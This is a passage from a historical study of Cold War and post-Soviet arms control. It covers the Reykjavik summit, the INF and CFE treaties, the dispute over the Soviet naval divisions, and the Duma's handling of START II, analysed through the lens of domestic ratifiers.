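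On the first day, Gorbachev proposed halving strategic (long-range) weapons and removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to promise not to withdraw for ten years from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty limited defences against missiles, so it was an obstacle to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop such defences, partly in space.

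Experts worked through the night under Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff. By the end of the summit, according to Nitze's *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* (1986), the halving would leave each side with 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Each side would also keep 100 intermediate-range warheads, none in Europe.

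### The last afternoon

The leaders spent the final session on two competing drafts, which agreed about the first five years and little else.

| | Final American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic arms | Halve strategic arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic arms, including bombers |
| Missile defence until 1996 | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" | Testing of space components only in laboratories |
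| After 1996 | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise | Negotiate what to do next |

The Americans singled out ballistic missiles because they arrive within about half an hour and nobody can call them back. The Soviet Union also had the advantage in them. Gorbachev asked why the Americans had left out bombers.

The State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) records a muddled exchange. Reagan said he had received a message during the break that the Soviets mainly cared about ballistic missiles, which Gorbachev denied. Reagan then said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), a translation of the Soviet record, words the exchange slightly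 differently. Both leaders clearly said they were willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, but neither side put this in a draft.

Reagan suggested that negotiators in Geneva write up an agreement for Gorbachev to sign in the United States. Gorbachev agreed but returned at once to missile defence, insisting that the text confine testing to "laboratories". The two governments read the ABM Treaty differently, and Reagan's phrase "permitted by the ABM Treaty" would have let each side keep its own reading. Reagan proposed leaving that question for their next meeting. Gorbachev replied that without an answer there was no package, because he would be destroying his missiles while the Americans tested a system for shooting them down.

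Each man then cited political trouble at home. Reagan said that the American right wing, long the Soviet Union's harshest critics, were already "kicking his brains out", and that giving way would hurt him badly. He asked Gorbachev to concede as a favour. Gorbachev said he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but he could not go back to Moscow if he accepted this one, because people there would call him a "dummy". Neither man gave way, and they left without an agreement.

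Gorbachev was probably not as tightly bound to the word "laboratories" as he had said. On 30 October, eighteen days after the summit, he and the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow testing in the air and at ranges on the ground, but not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, regarded this as a serious concession. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. That goes a little far, since the new position kept the ban on tests in space that he had asked for in the last minutes of the summit.

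Reagan's excuse, that conservatives would resent any limit on SDI, was also believable but incomplete. He did not mention the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the NATO allies, who were about to object to giving up the missiles.

### What the Chiefs and Congress thought

Reagan had not asked the Joint Chiefs about the ten-year plan. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, told a House Armed Services panel in November that the chiefs had no chance to send advice once the talks began. He called it "unusual" to make such an offer without consulting them (Los Angeles Times, *Military Kept on Sidelines, Panel Told*, 1986). A lieutenant general represented Crowe in Iceland, but the Office of the Historian does not list him among the eight advisers who reviewed the first day's talks with Reagan at the embassy. Gorbachev brought Akhromeyev and put him in charge of the military talks.

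Reagan had already proposed eliminating ballistic missiles in a letter to Gorbachev on 25 July, after consulting the allies, but the letter set no date. At Reykjavik he added a deadline of 1996, and most of the military objections were to that deadline.

On 27 October Crowe told Reagan in person that the Chiefs supported the deal on intermediate-range missiles and could live with halving strategic arms, although the risks would rise for a time. But he warned that eliminating all ballistic missiles might put the United States at a distinct disadvantage by 1996, and said the Chiefs "cannot advise that we move in that direction". By Nitze's account, Reagan did not answer this objection directly. He later said that getting rid of nuclear weapons should favour the West and that the Soviets could not afford an arms race.

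The Pentagon's civilians were less hostile. Before the meeting, Iklé had told Crowe in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* that the United States might well be better off without ballistic missiles, since bombers are slower and easier to find. He worried most that the Soviets could hide hundreds of missiles. He also warned against using a computer analysis built on arbitrary assumptions to persuade the president to back away.

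In Congress, the military's usual advocates sided with the Chiefs. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told Crowe that he should have been more assertive and would "have to squeak a little more". Sam Nunn, whose support Carter had sought for SALT II and who was about to chair the Senate committee, asked how the United States would offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces once the missiles were gone. Congress later required the Chiefs to report on the Reykjavik offer, and Nunn released a version of their answer in January 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Iceland Offer Seen Leaving U.S. Vulnerable* quotes his conclusion that a president should get military advice "before, and not after" making such proposals.

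### The allies' veto

Putnam counted trade unions as ratifiers when a government's promise depended on their cooperation. NATO's European members were in much the same position, although they had no vote on a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They provided the bases for American forces in Europe, and if NATO gave up ballistic missiles, they would also have to help pay for the larger armies that would replace the missiles.

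Britain also had an interest because it was buying Trident, an American ballistic missile, for its own submarines, and the United States could hardly have kept supplying such missiles if it had given up its own. The opposition Labour Party was promising to scrap Britain's nuclear weapons, and Reagan had just made that idea sound respectable.

Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher flew to see Reagan at Camp David, the president's country retreat, in mid-November. According to the speaking notes her adviser prepared, *Camp David* (Powell, 1986), she was to say that there was "no practicable prospect" of Europeans matching Soviet conventional forces, and that they would be more likely to seek an accommodation with Moscow. She was also to complain that Washington had failed to consult Europe about a fundamental change in the alliance's strategy. The strongest political argument in the notes is that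 the proposal could "bring to power governments which would remove American bases". Italy had made a similar threat over Trieste in 1954.

Thatcher wanted Reagan to drop the ten-year goal or, failing that, to make any cuts beyond 50 percent depend on fixing the conventional imbalance. She could offer him public support for SDI research and for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. Her adviser had drafted the press statement the British hoped to see.

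Thatcher read out the agreed statement on 15 November, and *Press Conference after Camp David talks (nuclear weapons and arms control)* contains the text. The statement gave priority to an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, a 50 percent cut in strategic arms over five years and a ban on chemical weapons. It confirmed that NATO still needed nuclear weapons of several kinds and that Britain would get Trident. It left out the elimination of ballistic missiles, the ten-year deadline and the abolition of nuclear weapons. When an American reporter asked whether her silence about ballistic missiles meant disapproval, she said that the listed steps alone would be "the biggest advance for years".

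Thatcher had not formally vetoed anything, and the offer remained open in Geneva. But Reagan repeated the statement's main points in a speech three days later and again left out the missile plan. The next day the head of his arms control agency, Kenneth Adelman, said the plan was "not operational" any longer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Joint Chiefs, Key Agencies to Study Plan*.

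### How the offer died

Reagan had not given up. On 3 November he had signed a directive ordering the Chiefs to plan for a world without ballistic missiles by 1996, without adding to the country's risks or the planned defence budget. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 250* reproduces it in full. The directive treats the written American text as the "offer of record" and leaves out the exchange about abolishing all nuclear weapons.

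The Chiefs discussed their work with Reagan on 19 December, and the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting* show one service after another raising problems. The air force would need tens of billions of dollars for bombers and cruise missiles that could get through Soviet defences, and tens of billions more to defend America against Soviet bombers and cruise missiles. The navy pointed out that Soviet submarines then guarding missile submarines would be free for other tasks. The army would have to speed up its modernization, at a cost of about $180 billion. Reagan assured them that he was not "living in a dream world". He said he had told Thatcher that serious talks on chemical and conventional forces would have to begin before the missiles were eliminated, which was close to her second-best request. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that the country had the resources to build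 up its conventional forces but lacked the will, and that "we don't have the votes".

Carlucci sent Reagan the Chiefs' final answer in April 1987 with a covering note (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*). The Chiefs said they could plan for zero missiles by 1996 with no extra risk or with no extra cost, but not both. Keeping the risk constant would cost about $390 billion more than planned, with roughly $139 billion for other nuclear forces, $110 billion for defences against Soviet attack and $140 billion for conventional forces. The allies would have to pay their share of the conventional build-up, and the Chiefs thought the prospects of that were "not good". Carlucci recommended no further work on the idea unless the Soviets showed some interest.

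The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua, also weakened Reagan when it broke that November. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, who had been trying to turn the missile plan into policy, resigned because of it. Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, says he does not know whether the scandal kept Reagan from overcoming the Chiefs' doubts. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Crowe had objected before the story broke, and Adelman disowned the plan six days before Poindexter resigned.

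### The missiles in Europe

The part of the Reykjavik package that the Chiefs and allies liked best, on missiles in Europe, became a treaty. The Soviet Union had aimed SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and since 1983 the United States had been deploying Pershing II and cruise missiles there in response. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev at first refused to settle the missile issue without a deal on SDI, but on 28 February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on the missiles separately.

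In April Gorbachev also offered to eliminate shorter-range missiles, those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. He included the SS-23, to the dismay of his own military. People called the combined offer the "double zero". The allies could not easily turn it down, because they had asked for restraints on these weapons and the Camp David statement had repeated the request.

West Germany nearly rejected the "double zero", the proposal to remove missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres from Europe. Most of the missiles left in Central Europe would be able to hit only East or West German territory. Many of Chancellor Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats wanted to keep some of the longer-range missiles or limit the shortest-range ones too, while his coalition partners, the Free Democrats, wanted to accept the proposal. Kohl agreed to it at the start of June 1987, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed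 it days later at a meeting in Reykjavik.

Kohl made an exception for 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles, which belonged to West Germany but carried American warheads. The Soviets refused to sign while those warheads stayed. The Americans replied that they could not bargain away another country's missiles. On 26 August Kohl removed the obstacle by promising to dismantle the missiles once the two superpowers had destroyed theirs. His promise was not part of the treaty, but the treaty might not have been signed without it.

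Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. By then Gorbachev had given up the 100 warheads that Reykjavik would have left him in Asia. The treaty let Soviet inspectors visit American missile bases in Europe. This formally required the host countries' consent, so Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands signed a separate agreement with the United States on 11 December.

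In the Senate, the hardest fight was over the ABM Treaty. In 1985 Reagan's lawyers had decided that it allowed far more testing of space weapons than earlier administrations had told the Senate. Nunn studied the record and concluded that the old reading was right. If a president could reinterpret a treaty after the vote, senators could never be sure what they were approving. They attached a condition to the INF Treaty that bound the United States to the meaning the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. Reagan objected to the condition but ratified the treaty anyway. The disagreement over what the ABM Treaty permitted had broken up the Reykjavik summit, and it also changed the terms on which the Senate approved the next arms treaty.

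The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. By then, allied governments had endorsed the double zero after months of argument, so senators who voted no could not claim to be protecting Europe. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles over the next three years, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

### Would a signed Reykjavik deal have passed?

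Reagan complained that a single word, "laboratories", separated the two sides, but they also disagreed about which weapons to eliminate. Gorbachev wanted to eliminate bombers too, so if Reagan had accepted the word, he would probably have come home with a more drastic deal than the one the Joint Chiefs refused to recommend. The American text would have required Gorbachev to scrap his best weapons while the United States kept its bombers and cruise missiles, and the CIA thought he was very unlikely to agree to that.

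If Reagan had signed the treaty anyway, it would have needed the votes of 67 senators. Opposition from the Pentagon had been enough to stop Ford in 1976, and this time the Joint Chiefs would have had Nunn and the main European allies on their side. Congress would also have had to find $390 billion over nine years, or about $43 billion a year, on top of an annual defence budget of about $300 billion, at a time when a new law tied federal spending to deficit-reduction targets. Both houses would have had to approve this spending every year, even after the Senate had approved the treaty.

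Reagan had an answer to this. He told his advisers in October that if he got an agreement with the Soviets, "the tone in Congress will change". He had a point, because it is easy to criticize an offer that the other side has already refused, whereas a senator voting on a signed treaty would have had to explain why the missiles should stay. Savranskaya and Blanton think the public would have overwhelmingly supported a deal, especially in Europe. The Chiefs had not called the plan impossible either. They had said what it would cost, and part of that cost was for conventional forces that the country might not need if the Soviets did not build up theirs. Reagan might have tried to win the Chiefs over with safeguards, as Kennedy did for the test ban.

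But the price was more than four times what Obama later promised for New START, even before allowing for inflation. Even Weinberger, who wanted more defence spending than almost anyone in Washington, called it "really quite unachievable". The Senate would probably have accepted the 50 percent cut but refused to commit to the second five years. Because Gorbachev had called his proposals a package, he could then have abandoned the whole deal, and the United States would have been guilty of involuntary defection from the largest arms agreement ever signed.

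On this view, Reagan was lucky that the talks failed, because he found out what the Chiefs and the allies would reject before he had promised it to anyone. Some participants thought the meeting had succeeded because each side had seen how far the other would go. Gorbachev said on the flight home that he was "even more of an optimist after Reykjavik". He also said he understood that Reagan was not completely free to decide. The Americans had learned that Gorbachev would accept deep cuts, no intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the American rule for counting the weapons on bombers.

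Gorbachev may have prepared most of these concessions before he left Moscow, and he might have made them in Geneva without a summit that frightened the allies. But he moved quickly afterwards, and the negotiators kept much of what they had settled in Iceland. In July 1991, he and President George H. W. Bush signed the START treaty, which limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads.

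## Gorbachev and the Soviet armed forces, 1987–1991

In November 1990 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting non-nuclear weapons in Europe. The weapons lists it had handed over the day before showed that three army divisions had moved to the navy, and Soviet diplomats argued that the divisions' equipment therefore did not count under the treaty. Before President Bush went to Moscow to sign START in July 1991, he reportedly told Gorbachev that there would be no summit until they settled the resulting dispute about tanks.

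Soviet generals had no vote on arms treaties, but officers compiled the lists of weapons, moved the weapons and would have to scrap them. They could therefore hold up a deal, much as Putnam's trade unions could hold up an austerity programme. They also resented Gorbachev for giving away a missile in 1987.

### The Oka missile

The Soviet army had only just begun to deploy the Oka, a missile that NATO called the SS-23. The military gave its range as 400 kilometres, the distance over which it had tested the missile. The INF Treaty covered ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so by that figure the Oka should have been exempt.

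Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces how the Oka missile came to be included in the INF Treaty. Shultz insisted that if the Oka did not count, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. On 13 April 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in principle with Shultz to count shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed it the next day. Shultz replied "I'm weeping for you" after Gorbachev complained repeatedly that the Americans kept forcing him to concede more.

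The transcripts show that Gorbachev had only Shevardnadze and Dobrynin with him when he discussed the Oka missiles. Marshal Akhromeyev arrived afterwards, when the conversation had moved on to long-range weapons, and nobody told him what Gorbachev had just given up. Newspaper reports the next day made it look as if Akhromeyev had been there throughout. Shevardnadze later implied that Akhromeyev had approved the concession, writing that he sat next to Gorbachev during the talks on these missiles. Akhromeyev and the diplomat Georgi Kornienko wrote in their joint memoir that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had left Akhromeyev out on purpose. Akhromeyev and the defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, were both on record as strongly opposing the concession.

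Defence Minister Sokolov called the decision to give up the Oka missile a "state crime". At the end of May 1987, an amateur pilot from West Germany flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, who seemed more loyal. Gorbachev did not tell the Politburo about the Oka until July, and officers who kept raising the subject faced threats of party discipline. By Akhromeyev's account, the military gave in only a week before the Washington summit. Kornienko told Savranskaya and Blanton that some officers never signed. The army had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

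However, the generals had not been entirely honest about the missile's range. In October 1987 a committee of senior officials met to prepare for Shultz's next visit. According to its papers, a modified version of the missile could reach up to 600 kilometres. The drafters advised against telling the Americans. They suggested lowering the treaty's minimum range to 400 kilometres, which would also have covered the planned American replacement for the short-range Lance, but the minimum stayed at 500.

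Some Russian experts believe that Moscow gave up the Oka in return for an end to the Lance replacement. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov 2024) describes exchanges that suggest the Americans had made no such bargain. In May 1989 Gorbachev complained about the new missile to Secretary of State James Baker, whose aide Rozanne Ridgway had taken part in the 1987 talks, and she said the negotiators had not discussed it. Gorbachev remarked that he had not finished destroying the Okas, and two days later Shevardnadze publicly threatened to stop destroying them. Bush's officials thought the threat was empty. They cancelled the Lance replacement a year later, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, and Chekov thinks the changes in Europe could have stopped it even if Moscow had kept the Oka.

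Gorbachev avoided a refusal by keeping Akhromeyev out of the room, but he also gave up a bargaining argument. Akhromeyev had helped to write Gorbachev's disarmament proposals and supported most of the treaty. If he had told Shultz directly that the General Staff would never accept losing the Oka, Shultz would have had some reason to believe him, and Gorbachev might have got something in return. Instead, Gorbachev got his treaty, but a group of officers thought their own diplomats had cheated them.

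### Limits on tanks and guns

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the weapons an army would need for a surprise attack. Sixteen NATO countries and six from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It applied from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification* gives the limits for each alliance, which included 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters as well as the ground weapons in the table. No country could hold more than about a third of the combined total, so the Soviet Union also had its own limits. Countries had 40 months after the treaty entered into force to destroy or convert any weapons above their limits.

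| | Limit for each alliance | Soviet limit | Soviet holdings, July 1988 | Soviet declaration, November 1990 | Moved beyond the Urals, 1989–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,150 | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,175 | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 |

How many weapons a country had to destroy depended on how many it had in the treaty area on the day it signed. The figures in the last column come from the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) and add up to 57,300 weapons that the army had moved out of that area in less than two years. Some went to units in the east, and most of the rest went into storage.

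Other accounts give different totals. Lowenthal (1992), in *The CFE Treaty*, puts the number of tanks removed at about 21,000, but this seems to be the whole fall in Soviet holdings since 1988. Soviet diplomats said that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks, which leaves roughly the 16,400 in the Soviet statement. The totals for armoured vehicles are harder to reconcile, probably because the negotiators agreed on a definition only in June 1990.

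The transfers greatly weakened the treaty. By Lowenthal's figures, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy or convert 74,000 weapons if it had signed in January 1990, but by November the number had fallen to 18,840.

The Soviet Union had motives for the transfers besides avoiding destruction of the equipment. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), it was also carrying out unilateral cuts that Gorbachev had announced in 1988 and bringing its troops home under agreements with East European governments. In March 1991, a British minister told Parliament in a written answer that the resulting stockpile was worrying but "not illegal under the treaty" (Hansard, 1991). The United States had also moved tanks out of Europe before signing, including 700 that went to Egypt.

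### Three divisions join the navy

On 18 November 1990 officials from the 22 countries exchanged books of military data in Vienna. The mood soured within days, according to the inspection history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet books listed three motor rifle divisions as naval forces, some of them in a new branch called coastal defence. The number of Soviet units open to routine inspection had fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

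The negotiators had agreed to leave naval forces out of the talks, and Moscow now claimed that this exempted any tank that belonged to the navy, even one permanently based on land. The other 21 countries replied that the treaty covered every weapon in its categories unless it listed an exception, and it listed none for naval tanks. The dispute involved 3,738 weapons: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Moscow also left out 1,701 armoured carriers that guarded its nuclear missiles, and a few civil defence vehicles.

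In December the chief American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow with a general from the Joint Chiefs' staff. They met Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, but not Shevardnadze, who resigned that month. Yazov refused to consider any change. According to an account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Woolsey said that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body".

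Every country had 90 days to correct its data. On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union made some corrections but kept the naval exemption, and Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Other governments also held off on ratification. When Shevardnadze's successor, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, asked Baker in March to reconsider, Baker said, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules."

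Moscow proposed several compromises. In January Bessmertnykh had offered to ask for no more exemptions if the Americans accepted this one. Later the Soviets suggested moving some of the disputed weapons beyond the Urals and leaving the rest uncounted. Bush was willing to let the Soviets keep their interpretation of the treaty if they made equivalent cuts, but the two sides could not agree on the details until Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington in late May. Even then, Lowenthal reports, Moiseyev asked to keep about 750 extra armoured vehicles on active duty, and the Americans refused.

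Baker and Bessmertnykh reached agreement in Lisbon on 1 June, and all 22 countries accepted it in Vienna on 14 June. In its legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow kept its naval divisions but promised to cut 3,738 weapons elsewhere to compensate. It could carry out half of most of these cuts beyond the Urals. For 753 of the armoured vehicles, it only had to replace the seats on one side with ammunition racks. The missile troops kept their 1,701 carriers outside the limits.

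In a separate political pledge, Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, and not to store the rest in sets that could equip new divisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that the deal was possible only because neither government had to abandon its interpretation of the treaty. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July, and the Senate approved it 90 to 4 in November.

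### Unable or unwilling?

The transfers beyond the Urals were neither deliberate cheating nor involuntary defection, because Gorbachev had not yet promised anything. The naval divisions are harder to classify. There is good evidence that he chose to cheat, but also good evidence that he could not make his army keep a promise, which would make it involuntary defection.

Some of the evidence suggests that the generals were acting without Gorbachev. In early October 1990 the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, told other diplomats in Vienna that his country would have 1,600 units open to inspection. Six weeks later the General Staff listed fewer than 1,000, so either Grinevsky had misled his colleagues or nobody had told him. In August 1991 Yazov joined the attempt to overthrow Gorbachev. Akhromeyev, by then Gorbachev's adviser, offered the plotters his help and killed himself when they failed.

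In *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, wrote that Gorbachev ordered Moiseyev "not to come home without this problem being resolved", and that Yazov would disarm the divisions only "over his dead body". Lunev's account would be the best evidence of a split if he were more reliable. He also wrote that an American advised Moiseyev to move the disputed divisions to the interior ministry, but the agreement left them in the navy. The inspection history attributes the "dead body" line to Woolsey.

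Other evidence suggests that the civilians went along with the generals. Shevardnadze had written to Baker in October 1990 with figures for the weapons moved east. Bessmertnykh argued for the naval exemption for months, and the government formally repeated the claim in February, when it was correcting other errors and could have quietly dropped this one too. The Soviet data books also listed the naval divisions openly, which would be unlikely if the government had meant to cheat. When Gorbachev finally sent Moiseyev to settle the matter, the visit lasted two days, and the foreign ministers had a deal about a week later.

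The Americans tried to judge Soviet intentions partly by counting weapons. At first they thought the Soviet data omitted 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, according to the inspection history, intelligence analysts had lowered that estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. But one senator still put the number at 18,000 that autumn and called the omissions deliberate fraud, in additional views attached to the Senate report, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. He quoted the acting head of the CIA, who had testified that some weapons reached the Urals a month or so after the signing and that others the Soviets claimed to have scrapped were still in the area. In December Bush reported to Congress that the under-reporting had violated the treaty.

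Late trains could explain some of this, since the army was moving tens of thousands of heavy weapons across a country in crisis. American estimates were also not always accurate. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact had just revealed that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had Oka missiles, which Washington apparently had not known about. Even a perfect count could not have shown whether Gorbachev or his generals had decided to leave the weapons out.

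Washington also held back the treaty and threatened to cancel the summit, which gave Moscow more to lose by refusing. In April Senators Claiborne Pell, Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden urged Bush to submit the treaty with a condition requiring strict adherence to the counting rule, which they thought would induce Gorbachev "to bring his military officials into line". The pressure worked, but its success does not show whether Gorbachev had been backing his generals. It could have changed his mind if he had, or, if he had not, given him an argument to use against them, as American pressure had done for Schmidt in 1978.

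The most plausible account is that the General Staff came up with the claim about the naval divisions, and that Gorbachev let it stand because he could not risk another fight with his officers. That winter he was relying on the army and the police to hold the Soviet Union together. If so, the breach began as something close to involuntary defection and became voluntary by February, when his government repeated the claim knowing the consequences. He seems to have been able to overrule the generals all along, but doing so was dangerous, and he put it off until the Americans made delay more damaging.

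### Japan's navy in 1930

Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, overruled his navy openly. At the London naval conference of 1930, the Japanese navy wanted 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers and in smaller warships overall. The compromise gave Japan just under 70 percent overall but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers, although the Americans agreed to build theirs slowly enough to keep the real ratio higher for some years. Hamaguchi's cabinet accepted it over the objections of the chief of the Naval General Staff, Admiral Kanji Kato. The constitution gave the emperor command of the armed forces, and Kato and his allies said the cabinet had violated that right because the emperor should take advice on such matters from his military staff, not the cabinet. The main opposition party made the same charge.

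Hamaguchi promised the navy money for aircraft and other forces that the London Naval Treaty did not limit, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. In November a young nationalist shot him at Tokyo Station, and he died of the wound the next year. Officers who opposed the limits gradually took over the navy's leadership. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and in January 1936 it walked out of the next London conference. Japan's last treaty limits expired at the end of that year. The admirals who had lost in 1930 escaped the limits by waiting for a government that agreed with them. Russian officers also had some success by waiting, since the members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe relaxed its regional limits for Russia in 1996.

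### What the dispute cost Gorbachev

By 1991 Gorbachev was a weak negotiator for three reasons. His ratifiers were strict, as Yazov had shown Woolsey in person. He needed agreements with the West and hoped for economic help from the G7, whose leaders he met in London that July. Other governments also doubted that he could deliver what he signed.

Resistance from Gorbachev's generals won him some concessions. The missile troops kept their carriers, some of the cuts were easier to make, and he never had to admit that his government had misread the treaty. These helped Moiseyev accept the deal, and the Americans might not have offered them to a leader who was firmly in control.

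Gorbachev would have done better to count the naval divisions from the start. He would still have had to cut the same 3,738 weapons, but he might have avoided promising to destroy 14,500 more beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Western governments were already worried about that stockpile and might have pressed for a similar pledge, but with less leverage. By leaving the divisions out, he also lost half a year and gave senators a reason to doubt his next set of figures.

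The Schelling conjecture probably did not hold for Gorbachev because the other side did not need a deal. Soviet troops were already leaving Eastern Europe under separate agreements, and the Senate committee noted that the United States would not have to destroy any of its own weapons, so it had little at stake. In 1977 Washington had made concessions to help Torrijos stay in power because it feared who might replace him. It had similar fears about Gorbachev, but a concession on the naval divisions would have rewarded the officers it was worried about.

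The generals did well out of the treaty, mainly because they had moved weapons beyond the Urals before it was signed. Even after the June pledge, about 42,800 of those weapons were safe from destruction.

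## START II and the Russian parliament, 1993–2002

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had less trouble with his generals over arms treaties than Gorbachev had. In July 1995, every commander who had testified to the defence committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, supported the START II treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Duma Surprised by Military Support for START-II* (1995). The Duma still took almost five more years to approve the treaty and added conditions that the US Senate never met, and the treaty never took effect.

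### A ban on Russia's main missiles

President George H. W. Bush signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993, seventeen days before he left office. It would lower START I's limit of 6,000 warheads a side to between 3,000 and 3,500 by 2003, and ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Such missiles make a crisis more dangerous because an attacker can destroy ten warheads by hitting one silo, which gives both sides a reason to fire first. According to the foreword to Pikayev's *Rise and Fall of START II* (1999), Yeltsin called START II "the treaty of hope".

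The ban mostly affected Russia, which had about half its strategic forces on missiles of this kind. The Americans relied more on submarines, whose missiles could still carry several warheads each. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* explains that the rules for removing warheads also favored the United States. A country could take up to four warheads off a missile instead of destroying it. Most American land-based missiles carried three, so the Americans could remove two and keep the missile. Most Russian ones carried ten and would still have six after removing four, so Russia would have to destroy them. Critics in Moscow calculated that the United States could store about 2,000 of the warheads it removed and put them back if it left the treaty.

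Russia would also have to spend heavily to stay equal with the United States. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, said reaching the permitted level would take 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles and cost $40–50 billion.

Many of the treaty's supporters agreed that it favoured the United States, but they disagreed with its opponents about the no-agreement outcome. Russia's weapons were wearing out, and supporters thought the country might have only about 1,500 warheads in ten years. Vladimir Lukin, the chairman of the international affairs committee, warned that without START II the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads and Russia would become "a second-rate nuclear power". Opponents thought Russia could keep up without a treaty by extending the life of its ten-warhead missiles and putting three warheads on its newest missile.

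### The Senate votes first

START II had to wait for START I, which took effect only in December 1994, after Ukraine had agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1995 Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, delayed START II for months over an unrelated dispute about how to organize the State Department. Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Duma that June, and elections in December made the Communists its largest party.

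Helms's committee approved the treaty that month by 18–0, with conditions that, according to the Congressional Record, needed no Russian agreement. The full Senate approved it by 87–4 on 26 January 1996. The U.S. Senate's *Resolution of Ratification* (1996) specified that START II did not oblige the United States to accept any change to the ABM Treaty, and declared missile defences "essential". It also declared that any later change to START II, including to its timetable, should return to the Senate for approval.

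On 21 February Yeltsin told President Clinton that the Duma could realistically finish its work by April, but that he needed "a sure, firm agreement" that the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, would not change. The White House's *The President's Discussion with President Yeltsin on the Russian Election* (1996) records Clinton replying that he had just vetoed a bill that would have undermined the treaty.

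### What Yeltsin got by looking weak

Yeltsin was in real danger of losing that summer's presidential election to the Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov. In the same call, he cited "this very important pre-election situation" when he asked Clinton to use his influence to raise a planned International Monetary Fund loan from $9 billion to $13 billion. The IMF (1996) approved about $10.1 billion in March, and its managing director denied taking sides. The Russian economist Andrei Illarionov called the loan "a very clear gesture of support for Yeltsin" in the Christian Science Monitor's *Raking in Loans and Doling Out Promises, Yeltsin Boosts June Bid*.

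On 7 May Yeltsin asked for another $2.5 billion, according to the White House's *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Yeltsin* (1996). He said he urgently needed the money for his election campaign, to pay pensions and wages. Clinton promised only to check with the IMF and some friendly governments. In *The IMF and Russia in the 1990s* (2006), Odling-Smee judges that the G7's concerns weakened the IMF and that a tougher position on Russia's budget in 1996–98 might have worked better.

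Yeltsin also won looser limits on Russian forces near the country's borders. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces set special limits for "flank" zones in the north and south. The southern flank included the North Caucasus, where Russia had been fighting separatists in Chechnya since December 1994. Russia missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting these limits.

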